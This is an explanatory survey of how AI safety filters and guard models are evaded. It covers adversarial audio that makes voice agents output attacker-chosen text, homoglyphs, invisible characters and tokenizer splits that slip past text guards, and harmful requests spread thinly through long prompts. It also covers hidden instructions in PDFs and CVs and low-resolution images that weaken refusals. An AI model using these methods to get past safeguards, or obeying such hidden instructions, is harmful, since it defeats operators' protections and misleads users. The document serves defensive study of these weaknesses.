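qₖ = Qₖ(rₖ) and rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − qₖ, for k = 1 to N
x̂ = G(q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N),

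where x̂ is the decoded sound. Suppose the encoder produces the vector (5.3, 2.2), and there are three codebooks with four entries each. One entry in the first is (6, 2). The second contains (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the third contains the four combinations of ±0.25.

| Codebook | Vector still to encode | Nearest entry | Sum of entries so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5.3, 2.2) | (6, 2) | (6, 2) |
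| 2 | (−0.7, 0.2) | (−1, 0) | (5, 2) |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.25, 0.25) | (5.25, 2.25) |

Each choice among four entries takes 2 bits, so the file stores this vector in 6 bits. The codec EnCodec produces 75 vectors a second and uses codebooks of 1,024 entries, so each choice takes 10 bits. With six codebooks, it uses 75 × 6 × 10 = 4,500 bits a second, or 4.5 kilobits per second (kbps).

Suppose a perturbation shifts the encoder's vector to (5.4, 1.9). The nearest entries in the first two codebooks stay the same, so a codec with only those two would still return (5, 2), removing the perturbation. In the third codebook, the nearest entry becomes (0.25, −0.25), which makes the sum (5.25, 1.75). The perturbation changed the second number by 0.3 in the encoder's vector, but that number changes by 0.5 in the sum. As with rounding in JPEG, a small change can disappear or become larger.

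A codec with more codebooks, or greater depth, therefore reproduces the speech more faithfully but also preserves more of the perturbation.

### Testing codecs against an unprepared attacker

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) measured this trade-off in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, using 1,000 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings. They placed each codec in front of the small "base" versions of two speech recognizers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. They tested three neural codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, with between 2 and 32 codebooks and no additional training, and compared them with MP3 and Opus.

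In the basic test, the attacker had full access to the recognizer, did not account for the codec, and tried only to cause errors. The perturbation could change each sample by at most 1/1,000 of the recording's peak. This raised Whisper's word error rate from 5.25% to 38.46%, while the rate with random noise under the same limit was 5.21%. The error rate of wav2vec 2.0 rose from 3.94% to 10.06%.

| Codec applied after the attack | Whisper's error rate | wav2vec 2.0's error rate |
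|---|---|---|
| None | 38.46% | 10.06% |
| MP3, 8 kbps | 19.59% | 17.51% |
| Opus, 4.5 kbps | 19.22% | 16.66% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.53% | 5.67% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.07% | 6.28% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.94% | 5.17% |

MP3 roughly halved Whisper's error rate but made wav2vec 2.0 perform worse than with no defence, probably because it damaged the speech itself. On an intelligibility measure with a maximum of 1, recordings scored about 0.84 after MP3 and 0.73 after Opus, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 after the neural codecs. Prescott and colleagues did not report error rates for clean speech after MP3 or Opus, so the exact share of errors due to the codec is unknown.

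The low bitrates also make the comparison less informative about ordinary recordings. MP3 and Opus were meant to match the neural codecs at about 4.5 kbps, but MP3 cannot go below 8 kbps, and Valin and colleagues give 6 kbps as the minimum for Opus. Voice notes and music normally use much higher rates, at which MP3 and Opus would harm the speech less and probably also remove less of the perturbation.

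Among the neural codecs, intermediate depths often gave the lowest error rates in this test, as the trade-off would suggest. A developer might conclude that one number of codebooks is best for security and build that number into a product.

### Why the best depth largely vanished

Prescott and colleagues then tested attackers who planned for the codec, using 500 of the recordings. Choosing the nearest codebook entry blocks gradients just as JPEG's rounding does, so they first used straight-through gradients combined with expectation over transformations, the standard remedy in image tests. They also let the perturbation reach 1/200 of the recording's peak, five times the earlier limit. Whisper's error rate was 59% with MP3 and 22% with Opus, but only about 7% with each of the three neural codecs.

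That figure is suspiciously low. With EnCodec, the error rate had been higher, 10.53%, when the perturbation was five times weaker and the attacker knew nothing about the codec. An attacker who knows the codec can always use the same perturbation as one who doesn't, so that knowledge should never make an attack weaker. The test must have missed harmful perturbations. Another sign of this is that the attack barely increased the loss it was supposed to maximize.

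Straight-through gradients work poorly for codebooks because they are computed as if the codec had changed nothing, so they don't show which other codebook entries are close or how choosing them would change the sound. An attacker needs both pieces of information to find a harmful perturbation.

The researchers therefore tested a second attack that took account of the codebooks. When it computes the gradient, it replaces the nearest entry with a weighted average of all entries. If dⱼ is the distance to entry j, the weight of that entry is

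wⱼ = exp(−dⱼ²/τ) / Σ exp(−dᵢ²/τ), summed over all entries i.

A small τ puts almost all the weight on the nearest entry. In the second row of the table above, the entry (−1, 0) has a weight of about 63% when τ is 1 and over 99.9% when τ is 0.1. The average changes smoothly with the input, so it has a useful gradient. The final score still came from the real codec, which picks a single entry.

This attack substantially raised error rates at small and intermediate depths and largely eliminated the advantage of intermediate depths. In most combinations of codec and recognizer, adding codebooks now reduced errors or made little difference, although DAC with Whisper was an exception. Intermediate depths had looked best because their coarse codebooks removed perturbations that the attacker had not fitted to them. Perturbations fitted to the codebooks survive the coarse rounding, which then mainly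 damages the speech.

The comparison between codecs was misleading for a similar reason. Straight-through gradients worked well against MP3 and badly against EnCodec, so the gap between 59% and 7% partly reflected how well the attack suited each codec. Similarly, the learned image codec Hyperprior looked invulnerable until the attacker used a better substitute for its gradient. Anyone evaluating a defence can easily check whether the attack makes progress on its own loss and whether a prepared attacker does at least as well as an unprepared one.

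Even the stronger attack may not be the worst case, because Prescott and colleagues reduced τ on one fixed schedule for every codec instead of looking for the most damaging schedule for each. They also tested only attacks that cause errors, not attacks that try to plant a particular sentence.

### Perturbations in the sound that codecs keep

In these tests, the attacker altered the waveform directly and the codec removed part of the change. In May 2026, Roh and colleagues tested perturbations confined to the kind of sound that codecs are built to preserve. They targeted Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, three open audio language models that take in sound directly and answer in text. The scenarios were a bank's voice agent, a system for screening job interviews, and classifiers for uploaded music. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's answer contained the attacker's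 chosen text word for word.

After Opus compression at moderate bitrates, these perturbations succeeded 85.5% of the time on average across the models and scenarios. Roh and colleagues also compared them with ordinary waveform perturbations of the same strength on 50 banking requests to Qwen2-Audio, making equal allowance for Opus in both cases.

| Opus bitrate | Perturbation in preserved sound | Ordinary waveform perturbation |
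|---|---|---|
| 16 kbps | 10% | 2% |
| 32 kbps | 50% | 16% |
| 64 kbps | 80% | 24% |
| 128 kbps | 88% | 26% |
| 192 kbps | 88% | 26% |

Roh and colleagues attribute the gap to frequency. The codec-robust perturbations had 88.4% of their energy below 4 kHz, where codecs use most of their bits, compared with 70.1% for the ordinary ones. Within any one frequency range, Opus preserved both kinds about equally well, which supports the view that frequency matters.

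Frequency may not explain the whole gap. Opus discards little at 192 kbps, yet the ordinary perturbations succeeded in only 26% of cases, so they may have been weaker even before compression. The experiment shows that Opus is an unreliable defence, but it is less clear how much of the gap the codec caused.

Strong compression still helped, as the results at 16 kbps show. In the banking scenario, AAC also cut the attack success rate to 2% or less for two of the three models, but the rate stayed between 54% and 66% for Qwen2.5-Omni. The perturbations in the direct comparison were large, about half the amplitude of the original recording, though the words remained intelligible.

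*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (June 2026) shows that a perturbation can survive even a defence that the attacker did not account for. It tested alterations to learned features of speech on a small Whisper model, and used WaveGuard's processing to clean the recordings without comparing transcripts. This reduced the word error rate from 61.06% to 15.47% for a simple waveform attack, but only from 75.43% to 57.03% for the altered features. AudioPure reduced the same two rates to 8.38% and 70.86%. Both defences remove changes that do not resemble speech, so they have little effect on speech-like ones.

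The attacks on audio language models required full access to the target model, and perturbations computed for one of the three models did not work on the other two. Services that run an openly available model are therefore the most exposed. The lack of transfer also weakens a text filter that relies on a separate speech recognizer, because the recognizer would probably transcribe only the caller's routine request. The filter would then find nothing to block, even as the bank's voice agent produced the attacker's text.

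## Characters, tokens and length limits in text filters

A text filter can fail on a sentence that looks ordinary to a person, even though software can copy text without losing anything. This can happen because computers can store the same sentence as different characters, or because a guard may divide those characters into tokens differently from the main model.

### Bytes, code points and normalization

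Unicode, the international standard for text, gives each character a number called a code point, written in hexadecimal after "U+". An encoding turns code points into bytes. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) reports that 98.5% of websites use the encoding UTF-8, which represents each code point as one to four bytes. The Latin letter "a" is U+0061 and takes one byte, while the Devanagari letter "अ" is U+0905 and takes three.

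Unicode can encode some characters in more than one way. The letter "é" can be the single code point U+00E9, or a plain "e" followed by U+0301, an accent that combines with the letter before it. The two look identical on screen, but a filter that searches for "café" in one form will not find it in the other.

Unicode normalization converts such variants to a single form, and Unicode defines four forms to choose from. NFC combines letters and accents where it can, and NFD separates them. NFKC and NFKD do the same, respectively, but also replace stylistic variants, such as the full-width letters of East Asian typesetting, with their plain equivalents.

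| Text | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| "e" plus combining accent | é as one code point | é as one code point |
| Full-width "Ａ" | unchanged | A |
| 2⁵ | unchanged | 25 |
| Cyrillic "а" | unchanged | unchanged |
| Zero-width space | unchanged | unchanged |

NFKC can thus change the meaning of a text, since 2⁵ is 32 and not 25.

A model's developers can specify a normalization form for its input, as Qwen's do with NFC, but the software that runs the model has to apply it. *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (2026) reports that llama.cpp and ollama, two popular programs for running open models, do not use this setting. If the input encodes accents as separate characters, the model then gets many more tokens than it would for the same text in NFC. A developer who runs a guard in one program and the main model in another could therefore give the two models different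 tokens from the same input bytes.

### Look-alike and invisible characters

The last two rows of the table are the hard cases. Cyrillic "а" (U+0430) looks like Latin "a" in most fonts, but it is a different letter, so no normalization form merges the two. Such look-alikes are called homoglyphs.

Invisible characters also have legitimate uses, so a filter can't treat their presence alone as evidence of an attack. The zero-width space marks possible line breaks in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which do not put visible spaces between words. The zero-width joiner combines a woman emoji and a laptop emoji into a single picture of a woman at a computer. The zero-width joiner and non-joiner also control how letters connect in several Indic scripts.

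Characters that are invisible to people may still reach a model as tokens. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, would follow instructions written in such characters and placed inside trivia questions. With no explanation of the encoding and no tools, the models followed at most 1.1% of the instructions. When they could run code, they followed between 0% and 11%. Rates approached 100% for the most susceptible models only when they could run code and were also told in the prompt about the hidden characters. Hidden text on a web page would therefore rarely succeed by itself, but an agent that runs code is more exposed than a plain chatbot.

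Invisible characters can also disrupt a guard when they carry no message, because they change how its tokenizer splits the visible words.

### How tokenizers split a word

Most language models use one of three kinds of tokenizer, and each learns its vocabulary from a large collection of text.

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts with single characters or bytes. During training, it repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token and records the order of the merges. It splits new text by applying the merges in that order. WordPiece, which the language model BERT uses, takes the longest entry in its vocabulary that matches the start of a word, then does the same with the rest. Unigram gives every token a probability p and chooses the split with the highest product:

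P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ).

Suppose a WordPiece and a Unigram tokenizer both have entries for "super", "superb", "bowl" and "owl", and someone types "superbowl". WordPiece takes the longest match at the start, "superb", and is left with "owl". Unigram compares the two possible splits. If its probabilities are 0.0004 for "super", 0.00005 for "superb" and 0.0001 each for "bowl" and "owl", then

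super + bowl: 0.0004 × 0.0001 = 4 × 10⁻⁸
superb + owl: 0.00005 × 0.0001 = 5 × 10⁻⁹.

The first split is eight times as probable, so Unigram chooses it. With BPE, the result depends on the order of the merges. If earlier merges have produced "super", "b" and "owl", the "b" joins whichever neighbour it is paired with first in the merge list.

One model's tokenizer can split "superbowl" into "super" and "bowl", while another's splits it into "superb" and "owl". Each model has to learn from its training data what its tokens mean together. A classifier that has learned to recognize a suspicious word from certain tokens may fail when a small change in spelling produces different ones.

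An attack published in 2025 exploited this weakness in classifiers for prompt injection, toxic text and spam. The classifiers mislabelled slightly altered text that the main model or a human recipient could still understand. The attack worked on classifiers with BPE or WordPiece tokenizers but not on those with Unigram tokenizers. A model family normally comes with its own tokenizer, so an operator can predict the risk from the choice of model. The proposed defence places a Unigram tokenizer in front of the existing one and translates its output into tokens the classifier already knows, so the classifier needs no retraining.

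Unigram tokenization does not protect against every character change. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DeBERTa-ConPara* that homoglyphs broke words into unfamiliar pieces in three models with different tokenizers, including DeBERTa, which uses Unigram.

Firestone and colleagues prove that tokenizing two parts of a text separately can give a different result from tokenizing the whole. With the Unigram tokenizer above, a cut after "superb" would force the less probable split. A cut can also fall inside a character. In one OpenAI tokenizer, the first token of "अ" contains only two of the letter's three bytes, so programs that convert each token to text as it arrives show "�" in place of the letter. Several widely used programs for serving models had this bug. A filter that checks a reply while the model is still generating it should therefore convert the accumulated bytes, not each token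 separately.

### Long prompts and short windows

A guard with a 512-token limit has to divide a longer prompt into windows. It usually gives each window a risk score sᵢ between 0 and 1 and blocks the prompt if the highest score reaches a threshold, often 0.5:

block if max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) ≥ 0.5.

This rule works if at least one window contains enough evidence. Zhou and colleagues found that harmful requests spread thinly through a long prompt could pass four guards from Meta, IBM and ProtectAI 92% to 100% of the time in the most effective arrangements. Overlapping the windows helps when a boundary cuts a suspicious passage in two, but it can't combine evidence that is far apart.

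Prompts that passed the guard did not always lead to harm. Gemini 3 Pro recognized the hidden request in all 200 of the team's prompts. The team counted a refusal as recognition if it referred to the request. The two models that went on to help had weak safety training. A well-trained main model can therefore act as a second check when the guard fails.

The simplest defence is to give the main model only as much text as the guard can inspect at once. Both then receive the same text, but the main model can no longer work on a long document as a whole. Alternatively, the guard can collect the most suspicious fragments from all windows and examine them together.

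Zhou and colleagues also propose adding up weak scores. Their rule subtracts a background level θ from each score, ignores negative results, and sums the remainder over runs of at least two neighbouring windows:

S = Σ max(0, sᵢ − θ).

θ was set to 0.1093 using 2,000 harmless long prompts. In the only test case, three neighbouring windows scored 0.3184, 0.3218 and 0.3157, all below the blocking threshold. These scores exceed θ by 0.2091, 0.2125 and 0.2064, which add up to 0.628, so the new rule blocks the prompt.

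This rule would miss many of the team's other examples. Several had a highest score between 0.02 and 0.06, which is below θ, so their sum would be zero. The rule could also block long harmless documents. Ten neighbouring windows that each score 0.16 would add up to just over 0.5 and trigger a block, although no window is very suspicious. Collecting fragments for a second check seems more promising, but it still depends on the guard picking out the right ones. There are also theoretical limits on what a filter much faster than the main model can detect.

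### Whether a guard represents what it misses

A guard can also fail when the whole prompt fits in its window. If someone encodes a harmful request, the guard may fail to decode it, or may decode it internally and still return "safe". The block rate is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. More training on verdicts can help only if the guard already decodes the request internally. Otherwise, the system has to decode the text before passing it to the guard.

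Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tried to tell these cases apart in two open guards, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion). They converted each of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics into 19 encodings. Twelve were ciphers or character codes, such as Base64 and Morse code. Two reversed the order of the letters or words, and five changed only the surface of the text, for example with homoglyphs or invisible characters.

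For each prompt, the researchers recorded the guard's verdict and its internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They fitted a probe, a simple classifier, to separate harmful from harmless plain-text prompts by their activations, then applied it to the encoded prompts without refitting. A probe fitted on encoded prompts could have succeeded by using any difference between the harmful and harmless sets, even if the guard had not recovered the prompts' meaning.

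Most of the probe's apparent successes disappeared when Zhang and colleagues added controls. Before that, an ordinary significance test had suggested that the probe worked on most of the encodings. For example, Llama Guard had seemed to represent 77 of 100 requests written in a simple letter-shift cipher, though it blocked none of them.

| Test, each added to those above | Encodings left, Llama Guard 3 | Encodings left, WildGuard |
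|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | 17 | 12 |
| Control for length | 6 | 7 |
| Comparison with undecodable text | 4 | 4 |
| Control for repeated items | 3 | 4 |
| Control for the surrounding sentence | 3 | 3 |

Length made the largest difference. The harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and this gap remained under every encoding, so the probe could do fairly well by responding to length alone. The significance test compared the probe's result with results for randomly shuffled labels. A second version of the test shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length.

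For the next comparison, the researchers needed encodings that the guards could not decode. The guards give only verdicts, so the researchers asked the general-purpose models from which the guards were built to write out the hidden text. One model failed completely on 12 of the encodings and the other on 14. The probe's score on an encoding then had to be clearly higher than its scores on the encodings that the models had failed to decode. The letter-shift cipher failed this test, so its 77 cases were an artefact.

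The probe had been fitted on the plain versions of the same 200 prompts, so it could score well on the encoded versions by recognizing individual prompts instead of detecting harmful content. When it was fitted on half the prompts and tested on encoded versions of the other half, its best score fell from 0.985 to an average of 0.845 over 200 random splits. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

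The last control tested the effect of the sentence that came before each encoded text and named the encoding. WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain-text requests that followed one such sentence, but only 25 of the 100 harmful requests in the encoding it named. Its blocks on that encoding were therefore not evidence that it had decoded the text.

Three encodings remained for each guard. One, reversed word order, leaves every word readable and served only as a comparison. For homoglyphs, the guards represented but did not block an estimated 3 or 4 requests per 100, and the range across splits included zero. The result was clearer only for text interleaved with invisible characters, where the estimate was 8 per 100 for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard, down from 17 and 23 before the control for repeated items.

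Zhang and colleagues regard the counts of 8 for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard as lower bounds, because a probe tends to miss some cases among unfamiliar prompts. However, their threshold can also inflate the counts. A request counts as represented if it scores higher than 75% of the harmless prompts in the same encoding, so a quarter of the harmless prompts would count too. WildGuard failed to block 29 of the 100 requests with invisible characters. If those 29 had scored like harmless prompts, about 7 would have passed the threshold by chance, as many as the study found. Llama Guard missed 17, so on the same assumption chance would account for about 4 of its 8.

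There is stronger evidence that the guards represent some of the harmful content in such text. On unfamiliar prompts with invisible characters, the probe scored about 0.77 for both guards, above the level for undecodable text. But this does not show that the guards could have used this content to reach their verdicts. Testing that would require removing the information from the activations and checking whether the verdict changes.

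Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 requests in any cipher. The probe's results don't show why, so these cases count as unmeasured and don't prove that the guards failed to decode the text. Guards built on different models can also behave very differently. Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 harmful requests written in full-width letters, while WildGuard blocked none.

### Normalization as a repair

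An operator can deal with invisible characters without settling this question, by using software to remove them before the text reaches the guard. On plain text, both guards blocked at least 98 of the 100 harmful requests. One guard also blocked 23 of the 100 harmless requests and the other blocked 45, and normalization cannot fix these false positives.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors of AI-written text with a cleaning step that removes zero-width characters, replaces homoglyphs using a table of 47 pairs, and applies NFKC normalization. Cleaning restored 97% of documents with inserted zero-width characters byte for byte. It reduced the share of human-written texts with these characters that one detector wrongly attributed to AI from 98.5% to 1.0%. On texts altered only with homoglyphs, cleaning restored the detectors to 86% to 104% of their normal detection rate.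 When the attack also swapped words, recovery ranged from 16% to 91%, since no character table can restore the original wording.

A longer table did not work better. The much larger list of look-alikes in Unicode's technical standard UTS #39 removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the short table, but it did not restore detection. It also raised the number of false accusations against unaltered human writing for four of the nine detectors, probably because the list is meant for comparing strings, such as two website names, and changes ordinary letters as well. For example, it replaces "m" with "rn", which turns "modern" into "rnodern".

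### What cleaning can damage

Many filters remove invisible characters indiscriminately. The cleaning step in *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, deletes every character from U+200B to U+200D, a range that includes both the joiner and the non-joiner. The emoji of a woman at a computer then becomes two emoji, a woman and a laptop. The usual Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" also contains a joiner, and the first syllable displays incorrectly without it. Graves therefore recommends targeting the specific patterns that hidden messages use. A filter could keep a joiner between two emoji or within a word in an Indic script, and remove it between two Latin letters, where it normally has no function.

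Accents pose a similar problem. The cleaning step in DeBERTa-ConPara removes them, which does little harm in English. In French, it would turn both "pécheur" (sinner) and "pêcheur" (fisherman) into "pecheur". Mady and colleagues tested only English text, so their results do not show how much removing accents would matter in other languages.

A service could limit the damage from simplifying text by giving the main model the original and running its check on a simplified copy. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a similar approach in a project to clean up the text of scanned books. Readers get a lightly normalized version, while software uses a heavily normalized one only to find duplicate passages.

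If a filter checks a simplified copy of the text while the model receives the original, it misses any invisible instruction that the simplified copy omits. A safer design removes dangerous invisible characters from both copies and applies lossy steps, such as dropping accents or NFKC normalization, only to the checked copy. The filter should also check the text that the model receives.

### Decoding until nothing changes

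Base64, percent-encoding and similar schemes need a decoder rather than a table of characters. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, describe a scanner for product descriptions that shopping agents process. It caught homoglyphs, zero-width characters and full-width letters, but missed instructions in Base64 or percent-encoding. For text with several layers of encoding, they propose decoding repeatedly until nothing changes, and scanning the result at every level:

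x₀ = x, xₖ₊₁ = N(xₖ), stopping when xₖ₊₁ = xₖ,

where N applies all the decoders once. The service blocks the text if the check flags any of the versions. Louck and colleagues have not tested this proposal.

Repeated decoding can make sense in a filter for a language model, despite the web rule against decoding a string twice. That rule assumes that the server decodes an address a known number of times, so the check can do the same. A language model may decode several layers itself, or run code that does, and nobody knows in advance how many. The filter should decode only copies made for the check and leave the model's input unchanged.

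With some encodings, it is also hard to tell when to stop decoding. "Football" is valid Base64, because it contains only permitted characters and its length is a multiple of four, but it decodes to meaningless bytes. The software needs a rule for when a decoded result looks like real text. It also needs a limit on the number and size of decoded versions, so that nobody can overload the check with a file that expands enormously.

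Checking more versions of a text also creates more chances for false positives. Even without the extra decoding, Louck and colleagues' scanner blocked 6 of 50 deliberately varied harmless texts (12%), though it blocked none of 1,000 ordinary shopping carts. The errors came mainly from Hebrew policy text, programming documentation and step-by-step tutorials. Repeated decoding could make such errors more common, because documentation often contains legitimate encoded examples.

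### Cleaning the input but not the training data

The developer of a text classifier can normalize its training data, the texts it later classifies, both, or neither. Mady and colleagues tested all four options for a detector of AI-written text, using RAID, a benchmark that includes 12 kinds of altered text. The table shows the share of AI-written texts that the detector found at a 1% false-positive rate.

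| Training data | Original text at inference | Normalized text at inference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.78% | 96.57% |
| Normalized | 79.48% | 94.52% |

Normalizing text at inference improved detection whether the detector was trained on original or normalized data. Almost all the benefit was on texts altered with homoglyphs or inserted zero-width spaces. Without normalization at inference, the detector trained on normalized data detected only 11.05% of texts with homoglyphs and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces, while the detector trained on original data detected 85.78% and 73.80%. Normalizing the input to the detector trained on original data raised both rates to 96.98%, the same as for unaltered text.

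Normalizing the training data hurt the detector because it erased examples the detector could have learned from. The cleaning step reversed the alterations, which turned many texts into exact copies of others in the collection, and deduplication then deleted them. This reduced a sample of 1,892 texts to 1,223, a loss of 35.4%.

Normalizing the training data lowered the detection rate by 14.3 points when the input was not cleaned at inference. When it was cleaned, the difference was only 2.05 points, which could be due to chance. Mady and colleagues trained each version once, and in a separate test, three runs of the same configuration differed by as much as 10.68 points. Keeping the original training data is still safer, because it gives the detector some protection if another program fails to clean the input or the cleaning step misses a new character.

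## Text inside pictures: OCR, low resolution and refusals

Cleaning up characters doesn't help a text filter check a sentence in a screenshot, because the file contains pixels, not characters. Other software has to extract the text first. The filter's result then depends on how accurately that software extracts it, and the main model may read the same picture differently.

### Two ways to read a picture

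A traditional OCR program works in stages. One network draws a box around each line of text, and another converts the contents of each box into a string of characters.

A vision-language model processes tokens from a picture, called vision tokens, alongside those of the user's message, so it can answer a question written in the picture without transcribing it. It can also transcribe the text on request, and some developers train models specifically for that.

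If a service runs a text filter on OCR output but gives the model the picture itself, the filter computes c(OCR(x)) while the model computes m(B(x)). When OCR garbles a faint or blurred line, the filter receives only the garbled text, though the model may still understand the original.

### Documents with two texts

A PDF file usually stores characters along with instructions for drawing them on the page. Software can extract the stored characters directly, or it can render the page as a picture and run OCR on it. Direct extraction returns invisible text, such as white letters on a white page, but misses words in a scanned picture, while OCR reads the scanned words but misses the invisible text. Before current language models existed, an attack called PDF Mirage exploited this difference by making online services extract text that differed from what people saw.

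Hidden instructions of this kind already appear in real documents. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) collected 113 documents that contained them, mostly CVs and research papers. In almost all the CVs, the instruction was to recommend the candidate. A filter that checks only the extracted text cannot distinguish a hidden instruction from the same words in plain view, which a paper about prompt injection could be quoting.

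Murray's tool, PhantomLint, therefore compares the two texts. It searches the extracted text for suspicious phrases, renders the small area of the page where each one should appear, and runs OCR on that area. If T is the extracted text and O is the OCR output, it computes

Δ = the words in T that are missing from O,

and raises an alarm if a suspicious phrase overlaps with Δ. OCR can be too good for this purpose. The program Tesseract could read off-white letters on a white background, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas first.

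PhantomLint found the hidden instruction in all 113 documents. It raised 3 false alarms on 3,257 conference papers, all caused by OCR errors, and took about 68 seconds per paper on a laptop. The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks because Murray found most of the documents by searching the web for common wordings of such instructions, and the tool looks for similar wordings.

Many services convert a PDF to plain text before any guard inspects it. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, point out that this discards the text's position, colour and drawing mode, which are the evidence that someone hid it. On their benchmark of 29,322 generated PDFs, the guard model PromptGuard missed most injections when given only the extracted text. A detector that also used the document's structure was 95.9% accurate on 973 files with hidden instructions and 973 harmless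 look-alikes.

A simple text-only classifier got a perfect score on new files from the same benchmark, but it failed tests designed to reveal shortcuts. It had probably learned to detect traces of how the files were made. All the harmless originals were one-page documents from a single generator, so the structural detector might also do worse on ordinary PDFs.

### Long text stored as images

Developers have also begun turning text into pictures to reduce the computation needed for long texts, which grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens. A picture of a page can need fewer tokens than the words on it. In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) tested how far pictures can reduce the token count, using a model released in October 2025.

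The encoder divides a picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels into 4,096 patches, then compresses them 16-fold into 256 vision tokens. The smallest mode uses 512 × 512 pixels and 64 tokens. The compression ratio is

text tokens on the page / vision tokens used,

so a page of 1,000 text tokens stored in 100 vision tokens has a ratio of 10. The model transcribed text with 97% precision at ratios below 10 and about 60% at a ratio of 20.

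Later systems are designed to avoid this loss. *FocusVTC* (2026) keeps a compressed overview of the whole text and lets the model reread selected regions at high resolution. The saving may also be smaller than the compression ratio implies. *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (2026) cites tests in which models wrote longer reasoning when they received text as images, and the extra tokens add to the cost.

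In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (January 2026), Liang, Ying and colleagues examined how much of DeepSeek-OCR's precision comes from reading and how much from guessing. They made pictures of ordinary English pages and of pages of random letters, which give a language model nothing to guess from.

| Reader | Ordinary text | Random letters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, 64 tokens | 88.0% | 19.8% |
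| DeepSeek-OCR, 100 tokens | 95.2% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, 256 tokens | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional OCR program | 94.4% | 89.5% |

When the picture has too little detail, the language model fills the gaps with likely words. It transcribed "ayreadl" as "already", and a scrambled "repeated" as "expected". Real pages don't consist of random letters, but even swapping two letters in 10% of the words lowered precision in the smallest mode by about 10 points.

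For a safety check, this guessing is worse than an obvious error. A filter may flag a garbled transcript as unreliable, but a fluent transcript contains no sign that the model has replaced a misspelled threat or an unusual name with a common word. Traditional OCR is not always safer, though. MinerU, another program that works in stages, scored under 10% on the random pages because it treated each page as a single box.

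### Weaker refusals at low resolution

Low resolution can also change how a model responds to text it has read correctly. Song, Han and colleagues tested this on ten models in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (May 2026). They took 770 harmful requests from existing benchmarks, wrapped each in a role-play scenario designed to weaken refusals, and rendered each as a picture at nine resolutions, from illegible to sharp, for a total of 6,930 pictures.

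An attack counted as successful if the model gave an unsafe answer. Three language models judged the answers and agreed on 95.9% of them; people decided the rest. In a separate test, Song and colleagues asked each model to transcribe the text in the pictures to measure how much of it the model could read.

Attack success followed an inverted U as resolution increased. At the lowest resolutions, the models could not read the requests, so they did nothing harmful. At intermediate resolutions, they could generally transcribe more than 80% of the characters but refused much less often. At the highest resolutions, they read almost perfectly, and attack success fell to roughly the level for typed text.

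| Model | Attack success, typed text | Attack success, picture at the worst resolution | Characters transcribed correctly at that resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 42.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7% | 32.5% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 36.7% | 86.2% | 95.4% |

Anthropic has replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 5, OpenAI has moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6, and both companies have released newer models since. The figures show that well-trained models could have this weakness, but not how severe it is in current models.

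The table also combines two changes, turning text into a picture and blurring that picture. Song and colleagues tested these changes separately on two models, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 and a large version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, with and without the role-play scenario.

| Form of the request | Doubao, request alone | Doubao, with role-play | Qwen3-VL, request alone | Qwen3-VL, with role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
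| Typed text | 0% | 17.3% | 0% | 31.4% |
| Sharp picture | 3.5% | 5.2% | 3.1% | 35.1% |
| Low-resolution picture | 9.2% | 47.1% | 11.7% | 67.4% |

Most of the increase came from lowering the resolution rather than from putting the text in a picture. Without role-play, low resolution roughly tripled the success rate but left it near 10%. The large increases required both a low-resolution picture and a text that already weakened refusals. Low resolution also raised the rate for requests in Chinese, by 21 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 27 for Qwen3-VL.

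"Legible" here means legible to these models. The separate OCR program PaddleOCR read only 67.7% of the characters at the same resolutions. A text filter that relied on its output would receive text with about a third of the characters wrong, while the model could still work out the request, perhaps partly by guessing from context. The filter and the model's own refusals can therefore both fail on the same picture.

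### Overload and other explanations

Song and colleagues attribute the weaker refusals to "cognitive overload". In their view, deciphering hard-to-read text leaves the model too little capacity to judge whether the request is harmful.

Their main evidence comes from probes like those that Zhang and colleagues used on guard models. At each layer of the model, Song and colleagues fitted a probe to separate 120 harmful texts from 120 harmless ones:

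p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations at the last token, w and b are fitted weights, and σ converts the result into a probability of harm. They then applied the probes to pictures without refitting them. The probes classified sharp pictures of harmful requests as harmful from the early layers onward, but low-resolution pictures only in deeper layers. Song and colleagues infer that the request gets past the early layers, where they think refusals begin, before the model has registered the harm.

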